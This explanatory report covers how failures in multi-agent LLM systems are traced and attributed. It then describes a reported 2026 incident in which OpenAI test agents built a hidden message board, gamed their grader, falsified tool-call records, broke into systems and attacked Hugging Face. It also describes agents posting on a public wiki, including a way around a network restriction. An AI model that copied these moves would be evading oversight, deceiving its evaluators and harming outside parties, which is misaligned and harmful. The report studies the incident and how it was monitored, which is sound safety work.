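Even a complete set of spans is hard to read. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts spans from MLflow, an open-source tracing tool, into two linked graphs. In the action graph, each node is one model operation, such as writing an answer, calling a tool or handing work to another agent, and the edges show how information flows through the run. The component graph shows the agents, tools and memory stores, and selecting an action highlights the components it used. AgentSeer builds both graphs with fixed rules, so no language model has to interpret the log. Because the component graph includes memory stores as nodes, an analyst can see connections that a graph of messages would omit.

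AgentSeer also uses the action graph for security tests. It attaches a malicious instruction to each action in the run, including messages between agents, tool calls and text retrieved from memory, and reruns that action. An automatic judge counts only severe unsafe outputs as successful attacks. Ordinary tests put the instruction in the user's request, so they can miss a model that refuses a harmful request from a user but follows the same instruction during a tool call or a handover.

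*Mind the Gap* (2025), a security study that uses AgentSeer, tests a system of six agents that analyse sales for an online shop. All six run on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Four user inputs produced 29 actions, and so 29 places to test. Wicaksono and colleagues report no success rates for the attacks, so their demonstration does not show how often such weaknesses occur. An operator also has to ask whether an attacker could reach each place. Anyone can plant text on a web page, but changing a message between two internal agents usually requires an earlier break-in. AgentSeer does not detect attacks during normal operation.

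### MAST and the kinds of failure

To learn why agent networks fail, researchers have also had people read and label logs. The most widely cited classification is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Experts read 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. After they had compared labels and revised the definitions over several rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A language model, which agreed with the experts at 0.77, made it possible to label many more runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the current collection at over 1,600 traces.

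Misalignment between agents made up roughly a third of the labelled failures. This category includes cases where an agent ignored another agent's input, withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. It also includes cases where an agent's actions contradicted its own reasoning, which could equally be called individual errors, so the share attributed to coordination depends partly on how the labels are grouped. The traces come from research systems working on test problems, and the proportions may differ in systems that companies use.

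Labelling a problem in a failed run does not establish that the problem caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that MAST's checking failures also appear frequently in successful runs. In their own analysis of a collection of attacks on agents, about 85 per cent of the successful attacks had reached the agent through the response of an online service. About 85 per cent of all the test cases delivered the attack that way, so the figure is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

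### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs with the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

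Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, do the same work in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both types of system and over tests with and without the right answer to the original question:

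| Method | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |

The best method for naming the agent did far better than chance, but the best method for naming the step did barely better. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it often got close to the right step but missed it. On the hand-built team's logs, it came within five steps of the label 43 per cent of the time this way, compared with 34 per cent when it read one step at a time. All three methods correctly identified which of the team's agents caused the most failures, so they were more useful for finding patterns than for judging individual cases.

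Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. If one agent took 20 of the 50 steps in a run and made the decisive mistake in one of them, choosing any of the 20 gives the right agent, but only one gives the right step. An analyst can also infer a lot from the agents' roles. A wrong fact from the web probably came from the agent that browses it, even if the analyst can't tell which page the agent misread.

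### How much depends on the record

Who&When contains what the agents produced but not the full instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that for at least 21 per cent of its failures, this is not enough for a reliable attribution. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, one of them a single agent with several modules. It includes each step's inputs, a description of the system and the means to run it again. An agent that searched these logs for the cause achieved the following accuracy, in per cent:

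| Available record | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and system description | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Complete record | 66 | 30 |
| Complete record and reruns | 67 | 33 |

The complete record improved step accuracy by about three quarters over outputs alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that PropGuard lost most of its advantage without a record of what each agent received. An operator who leaves content recording off for privacy therefore loses much of the ability to explain failures later. One compromise is to store the content separately, delete it after a few weeks and let only investigators read it.

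How an agent's software presents a text can matter as much as the text's wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models saw the same false claim presented either as their own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models' rate of explicitly correcting the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it was attributed to one of the other sources. A useful log would therefore record both the text an agent received and the source its software attributed it to.

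### Results in 2026

Newer methods are much better at finding the step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a model's internal activity instead of asking it for an opinion. A language model reads the log, and ReCast extracts the numbers that represent each step inside the model. A smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the cause. The team compared ReCast with CHIEF, which turns logs into causal graphs, and with GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time. The table shows exact-step accuracy in per cent, with the 2025 results for GPT-4o where they exist:

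| Failures | Random | GPT-4o, best of three methods | GPT-5.6 Luna | CHIEF | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled by program | 16 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 45 |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 6 | 9 | 19 | 24 | 33 |
| TraceElephant, assembled by program | 13 | – | 29 | 24 | 36 |
| TraceElephant, hand-built team | 6 | – | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| Who&When Pro | 26 | – | 64 | – | 91 |

ReCast still named the wrong step in more than half the cases on the first four sets, but its shortlists were more useful. For TraceElephant's program-assembled teams, the labelled step was among ReCast's first five choices 78 per cent of the time. ReCast needs access to a model's internals, but that model can be an open one that had no part in the original run.

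The 91 per cent on Who&When Pro comes from an easier problem. According to *CatchBench*, the dataset contains 12,326 failures that its creators produced by inserting a controlled error into a run. Each failure therefore has one known starting point, which real failures may lack. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on other failures from the same dataset, so it may have learned to recognise the inserted errors themselves.

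Scores also depend on how close a prediction must be to the labelled step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) accepts the labelled step or any of the three steps before it. By this measure, six recent models scored between 54 and 74 per cent on Who&When's logs from program-assembled teams and between 21 and 33 per cent on those from the hand-built team. The logs from program-assembled teams have at most ten steps, so four acceptable steps can cover a large part of the log.

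### When there is no single decisive step

Some disagreement with the labels may come from different definitions of responsibility rather than from error. Suppose B puts a wrong price in a plan, C approves it although C's job is to check prices, and D pays. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, which here is B's. Chen and colleagues assign responsibility to the step at which the failure became inevitable. The run is recoverable as long as a reviewer can be expected to catch the mistake, so their definition makes C responsible. A method that names C for this log would therefore be marked wrong on the first benchmark and right on the second.

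Both answers are useful. Correcting B prevents this kind of mistake, and correcting C also catches mistakes by others. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes the answer depend on the auditor's question. An auditor can ask where a payment's amount came from, which leads to B's plan, or which policy permitted the payment, which leads to C's approval.

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive mistake, the analyst imagines correcting one step and every action after it. Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any log decisive, even a harmless one, because everything after it goes well in the imagined run. Labellers may not have applied the definition so strictly, but *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that Who&When typically marks the first step where a potential mistake arises.

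Jin and colleagues instead define a step as decisive if the system succeeds when it runs again from the corrected step. Suppose that A reports the wrong delivery address and B independently orders the wrong quantity. Unless the rerun happens to avoid the other mistake, correcting either one alone still leaves the order wrong, and no step is decisive. Since language models' outputs vary from run to run, a correction may also succeed in six reruns out of ten, which makes decisiveness a matter of degree.

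*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. Three specialists independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. All three marked only 16 per cent of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 28 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56 per cent. For example, some expected an agent to search the web first, while others accepted an attempt to solve the problem with code. The figures overstate disagreement about the main cause, since a strict reader who marks many minor faults will differ from a lenient one even if both would name the same decisive step. When Chen and colleagues asked for one step and one component, first-round agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component.

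In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times, ranked steps by how often it marked them, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 for hand-built systems and 0.79 for program-assembled ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Models can evidently find steps that experts consider faulty. But this measure gives credit for finding any of several steps, so it does not show that models can reliably name one main cause. Combining single runs of three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, raised the score for hand-built systems to 0.50. An operator can therefore get a better shortlist by combining different models than by running one model repeatedly.

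### Rerunning instead of reading

The method described earlier for measuring influence, changing a message and rerunning the system, can also test a suspected cause of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs such a test, or a method validated against such tests. The investigator restores the system to the moment before the failure, changes only the suspected item in what the agent sees, and compares the continuations with those of an unchanged copy. For example, to test whether C approved the plan because B vouched for the price, the investigator could remove B's assurance and count how often C still approves.

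Restoring the system exactly is hard because a saved state can omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment, whose tools failed at random, in 24 states and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed, and saving that position removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed these errors. The final scores never changed, so it is unclear whether such errors would mislead an investigator in practice.

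Agent networks add further obstacles. If D has already paid the wrong price, changing the price in C's context leaves C with a record that contradicts the bank account. The investigator has to go back to before the payment or restore the account in a simulation. The investigator also has to restore shared files, because another agent may have changed them since. In the chair example, the buyer can rerun A and B with a corrected quote to test how they used the number, but only the supplier can rerun S to find out where the number came from.

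## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at the same time to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone, so the planned graph had no edges between agents. But about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

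OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

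### Isolated agents with a shared store

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the flag, which proves that it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

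Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, but all could install software from the same store, an internal copy of Artifactory. The store did not keep its users apart, so an agent could see what others had fetched. Every agent was therefore connected to the store in a two-part graph of agents and objects before any of them wrote a message. Like the purchasing agents' shared file, the store was a channel missing from the intended graph.

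About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, but with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

The July board followed an earlier one. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, after agents had broken into it, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents had a new board. According to OpenAI, the internal model had been in training while the old board existed, and training had in rare cases rewarded the use of improvised channels. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned. This kind of influence reached the July agents through training,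 so a graph of those agents has no edge for it.

### How the network grew

Some agents were exchanging messages by about 16:00 UTC on 8 July. The main board started around 23:00, when an agent that did not know about the earlier exchanges got stuck on an impossible task and asked for ideas. This agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

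Agents grouped some messages into directories by topic from early on, but the main listing soon became too long to read easily. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages. Nobody used it. Around five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently independently, and announced it to the others. This second mailbox held 12 messages by 11 July. A third agent then looked at a mailbox of this kind, copied the convention and eventually received 124 entries. Wijk and colleagues count about 19,500 entries in mailboxes by the end of 13 July. Without the transcripts, a monitor could not have distinguished the copied mailbox from the one apparently invented independently.

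### Delegation

About ten hours after the main board started, an agent appeared with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it began dividing the work among hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These shares are rough because they combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

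PHASEONE[big]'s influence extended beyond its own messages, because agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent, but the result suggests that counting only the assignments an agent gives out directly can badly understate how many others it affects.

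PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could end their attempts at the task. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of other agents.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When one file's owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the missing file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did.

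A veto could also prevent harm. One agent had access to someone else's email account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In a graph that records only who wrote to whom, this exchange looks the same as one in which an agent passes on a stolen password.

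### Impersonation and signed messages

Names on the board were only text, so any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Within about half an hour, agents began signing messages cryptographically. An agent published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same publisher. They could not independently check who the publisher was, so the first agent to claim a name with a key could keep that name.

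By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures help an investigator decide which messages had the same sender, but the agents started using them too late for this to help with most of the network.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass the test anyway. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, yet this false belief spread across the board and led to much of what the agents did next. They set up large projects to deceive the imaginary scorer and searched Hugging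 Face for clues about how it worked.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Of 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90 per cent took part, though some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

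Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' logs | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
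| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined after reading the board, without being ordered to, so a graph of assignments alone would miss most of the recruitment.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended these runs, but they could not find out what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

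### How the investigators rebuilt the graph

The messages survived in the store. OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these began with a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of those were fragments of files, since agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and they believe several thousand more remain among the entries they could not classify.

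The copy of the board recorded what agents had posted, but the names in the messages did not prove who had written them, so the investigators needed transcripts to identify writers and readers. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI traced a sample of messages about the attack, it found that these transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. It then used a simple search to select and supply 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

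The larger set changed the investigators' conclusions. In their second draft, they had been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They discovered that some agents had falsified records of their own tool calls only when they had the larger set. They could also then match messages with transcripts, and learned that the node "PHASEONE", which they had taken for the name of a stage in a joint project, was an agent.

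To see how complete the new set was, they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the writers:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely writer or its script, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no writer | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of it. The first claim is slightly too strong if it is based on the sample alone, because 99 successes in 100 are also compatible with a true rate just under 95 per cent. The second fits the sample, which is compatible with a true rate between about 86 and 97 per cent.

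The test measured whether the transcripts included the writers of messages on the main board. It could not show how much agents communicated elsewhere, and it did not measure how many readers the investigators had missed, although an edge between two agents needs both a writer and a reader. For a later dataset, a language model picked out up to five important messages that the agent wrote and up to ten that it read in each stretch of transcript. The model counted a message as read only if the agent did something with it, and scored how much the message had changed the agent's behaviour. The resulting dataset is closer to a graph of influence than a list of deliveries would be, but it omits less important messages by design, and its scores depend on the model's judgement.

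The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example from its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was wrong by about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly measured accuracy over short gaps and provides little evidence about long ones.

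A timestamp error of a few minutes hardly affects a chart of activity by hour, but it can reverse the apparent order of two agents' actions. When one agent read another's message, the investigators could tell without timestamps that the message came first. They were less certain about which agent discovered something first. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified a tool record before the agent that made the method widely known, but an inaccurate timestamp could explain this.

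### What the rebuilt graph leaves out

The agents also communicated through other parts of the store, and some passed files through outside services or Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unapproved communication within the store. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their own searches suggest that channels outside the store carried a small minority of the messages.

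Most transcripts are missing some activity. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's environment, which erased its recent transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state. The agent's messages stayed on the board, and one agent noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the activity. Other transcripts seem to end too early.

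Agents could also have edited or deleted messages, because they had administrator access to the store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators saw attempts to do so before 14 July but no successes, and they think such edits are unlikely to have changed the record much. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified the record of a tool call to show a command or result that was not real. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about, and well-made falsifications would be harder to find.

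OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered records in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if the monitors read a different log or if OpenAI did not count the same cases. Neither document explains the difference. An operator who plans to rely on transcripts should find out which logs the agents can affect.

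The investigators could not read all the material because many individual transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators noticed no lies by the analysis agents but could not rule them out. The investigators also had little time to read the results of two searches directly relevant to the graph, one for large joint projects and one for team structures.

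### What OpenAI monitored

OpenAI monitored its research systems mainly for signs of an ordinary break-in. It already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mostly on agents that did programming work inside the company. The test also ran without the filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI nevertheless had several signs of trouble:

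| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
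| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator access to the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | OpenAI stopped the test and, the next day, connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or did not realise how much the communication mattered, when they dealt with the early July break-in. Responders had therefore found a communication link that should not have existed two weeks before the attack began, but OpenAI did not then look for the rest of the network. OpenAI's report lists no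 alerts between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The times in its own report are consistent with this claim. Agents posted the first message on the rebuilt store at 16:01 on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alarm more than a day early would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the main board had existed for almost 30 hours, and agents had reached the internet and run code in another organisation's cloud sandbox. Agents posted the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41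 on 10 July, so an alarm triggered by that post would have come less than a day before the breach.

A competent reader of these transcripts would probably have found something alarming within hours, because the agents were open about what they were doing. Many wrote excitedly about discovering the board, and they often acknowledged that they were going beyond their task. One noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Wijk and colleagues found much reasoning about getting past automatic security checks but very little about deceiving people.

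But OpenAI built the monitor and made the claim after it knew what to look for. It does not say which transcripts it tested, how many alarms the monitor would have raised on them, or how many would have been false. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a low rate of false alarms could make the real ones hard to find. The independent investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's claims, and Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication.

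Staff also have to act on an alarm. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This new rule may matter as much as the monitor. Chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have produced an early warning, but it seems this would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had responded differently than it did in June.

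Unlike monitoring the graph, reading chains of thought does not depend on which channel the agents use. A monitor on the main board would have missed files passed through an outside service, but the sender's reasoning might still have mentioned them. The method does depend on agents writing down what they intend. These agents worried about a scorer reading their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. Agents that expect somebody to read their reasoning may be less candid.

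A rule about which agents may communicate would have been simple here. OpenAI intended no communication between agents, so any message would have violated the rule, whatever its content. Recognising a message is harder, because agents can leave traces in a shared store just by fetching software. A detector trained on the store's other entries would have learned to accept cheating as normal. There were roughly 19 million of these entries, and a sample suggested that over 90 per cent came from agents cheating on cyber tasks and less than 5 per cent from legitimate use. Giving each agent its own store would have removed this channel without any need for detection.

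### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set many of the limits on the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response, the boards that agents used during training, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

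OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, except the general terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and gave feedback on emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. They could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

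Wijk and colleagues acknowledge concerns about their independence. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. Both considerations, they say, affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text says so. They add that OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they asked for better data.

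This reply is fairly convincing for the history of the board. The investigators had most of the relevant transcripts, tested how complete they were and published results that embarrass OpenAI. But the reply does not help with the questions that the terms excluded. Readers still depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew in June, why nobody stopped the test and how well its new monitor works.

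The cut-off date also affects the graph, because a graph that ends on 13 July omits two important events. After that date, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. This information passed between agents that may never have run at the same time.

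### What a single transcript could show

Most of the harmful acts would have been visible to a monitor that read one agent's transcript, including its chain of thought. Many agents individually used a forbidden channel and attacked an outside company, so this was not a case of safe agents forming an unsafe system. Other questions required several transcripts, the messages on the board or further runs:

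| Question | One agent's transcript | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent use a forbidden channel? | Usually enough | None |
| Did it attack an outside company? | Usually enough | None |
| Did it falsify a tool record? | Often enough, because the preparations are visible | A log that the agent cannot change |
| Who first set the work it was doing? | Shows only who passed the work on | The chain of assignments through other transcripts |
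| Who used a credential that it posted? | Shows only the post | The transcripts of the readers, in time order |
| Did a message come from the agent it names? | Shows what the agent itself wrote | A match between the message and its real writer |
| How large is the network, and who coordinates it? | Gives clues at best | The combined record of all agents |
| Would the agents have attacked without the board? | Cannot show this | Runs of the same tasks with and without a board |

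A per-agent monitor could thus have raised the first alarm. The graph would have been more useful for the response. In June, responders traced an alert to one test run and let the run continue. A count of the agents on the board might have convinced them that they faced a growing network, and the chain of assignments would have shown which agents to stop first. But stopping a single coordinator might not have helped for long, since the founder had handed its work to PHASEONE[big], and other agents later led the attack on Hugging Face.

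The question in the table's last row remains open. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the misconduct, and the sudden rise in participation on 11 July fits that explanation. But comparing agents on the board with those that never found it would not answer the question. Agents were more likely to join when their tasks were harder and when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and either condition could also lead an agent to attack without influence from other agents. A fair test would run the same tasks with the same limits on reasoning in closed simulations, some with a board and some without. Outsiders cannot run this test on the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI does not let them use it.

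## Agent communication on public websites

The people who investigated the July message board used OpenAI's internal records. People outside an AI company usually have only what agents leave on public websites: the text of their posts, the names on them, and sometimes the time and network address of each edit. In 2026, outsiders studied agents on a little-used German wiki, where agents left messages that their developer had not intended, and on Moltbook, a social network built for agents.

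### The posts on the wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that agents wrote on public websites between May and early July. About 17,000 of these were on DSEwiki, a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

The team started looking for agents after the attack on Hugging Face and found the wiki in late August. According to their account, quoted in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of website agents might be able to write to, then used a script to check each kind it suggested, including early wikis. A search like this finds agents only on the kinds of site it covers, so it can't show how common such boards are.

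The agents were answering timed questions from public data, usually five in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes in which it could do research but did not know what would come next. It had only about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an answer on the wiki was very useful to them. OpenAI let these agents read the web but did not intend them to write on it.

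| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first post on DSEwiki, mainly lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them away |
| 16 June | Agents start to address one another and make about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and makes a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ |
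| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses first open the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits |

The dates of edits on DSEwiki come from its edit history, which the team also used to rebuild deleted pages. The wiki also publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, and this log dates the visits from OpenAI. The dates in agents' names, such as "OAIResearchMar26", can't be used to date the posts because OpenAI had apparently told each agent that it was running on a different, random date.

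"These agents never write on the web" is a safety property, and a single post violates it. Once outsiders had established whose agents these were, they could prove the violation from public traces alone. They could not have proved compliance, because even if the wiki had been empty, the agents could have posted on other websites. Some posts also show that one agent had read another's. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked.

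### Why the posts point to OpenAI

Von Arx and colleagues had several kinds of evidence about who ran the agents. Each has another possible explanation:

| Evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the names suggested a link with OpenAI | Anyone can type a name |
| 98.5 per cent of the edits on DSEwiki came from Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses | Azure has many other customers |
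| OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually opened a page within minutes of an edit | OpenAI's customers use the same tool |
| People on OpenAI's office network visited on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day | OpenAI may have been investigating a customer's agents |
| The agents used over 3,700 names in six weeks | A wealthy customer could have paid for this |

Together, this evidence made OpenAI's own agents the most likely explanation. The timing of the office visits was the hardest part to explain any other way. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

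The researchers think this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face in July. Their main reason is that OpenAI had authorised the wiki agents to use the web, whereas the July agents first had to break out of a closed environment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The two groups also had different tasks, and OpenAI has said the incidents were unrelated.

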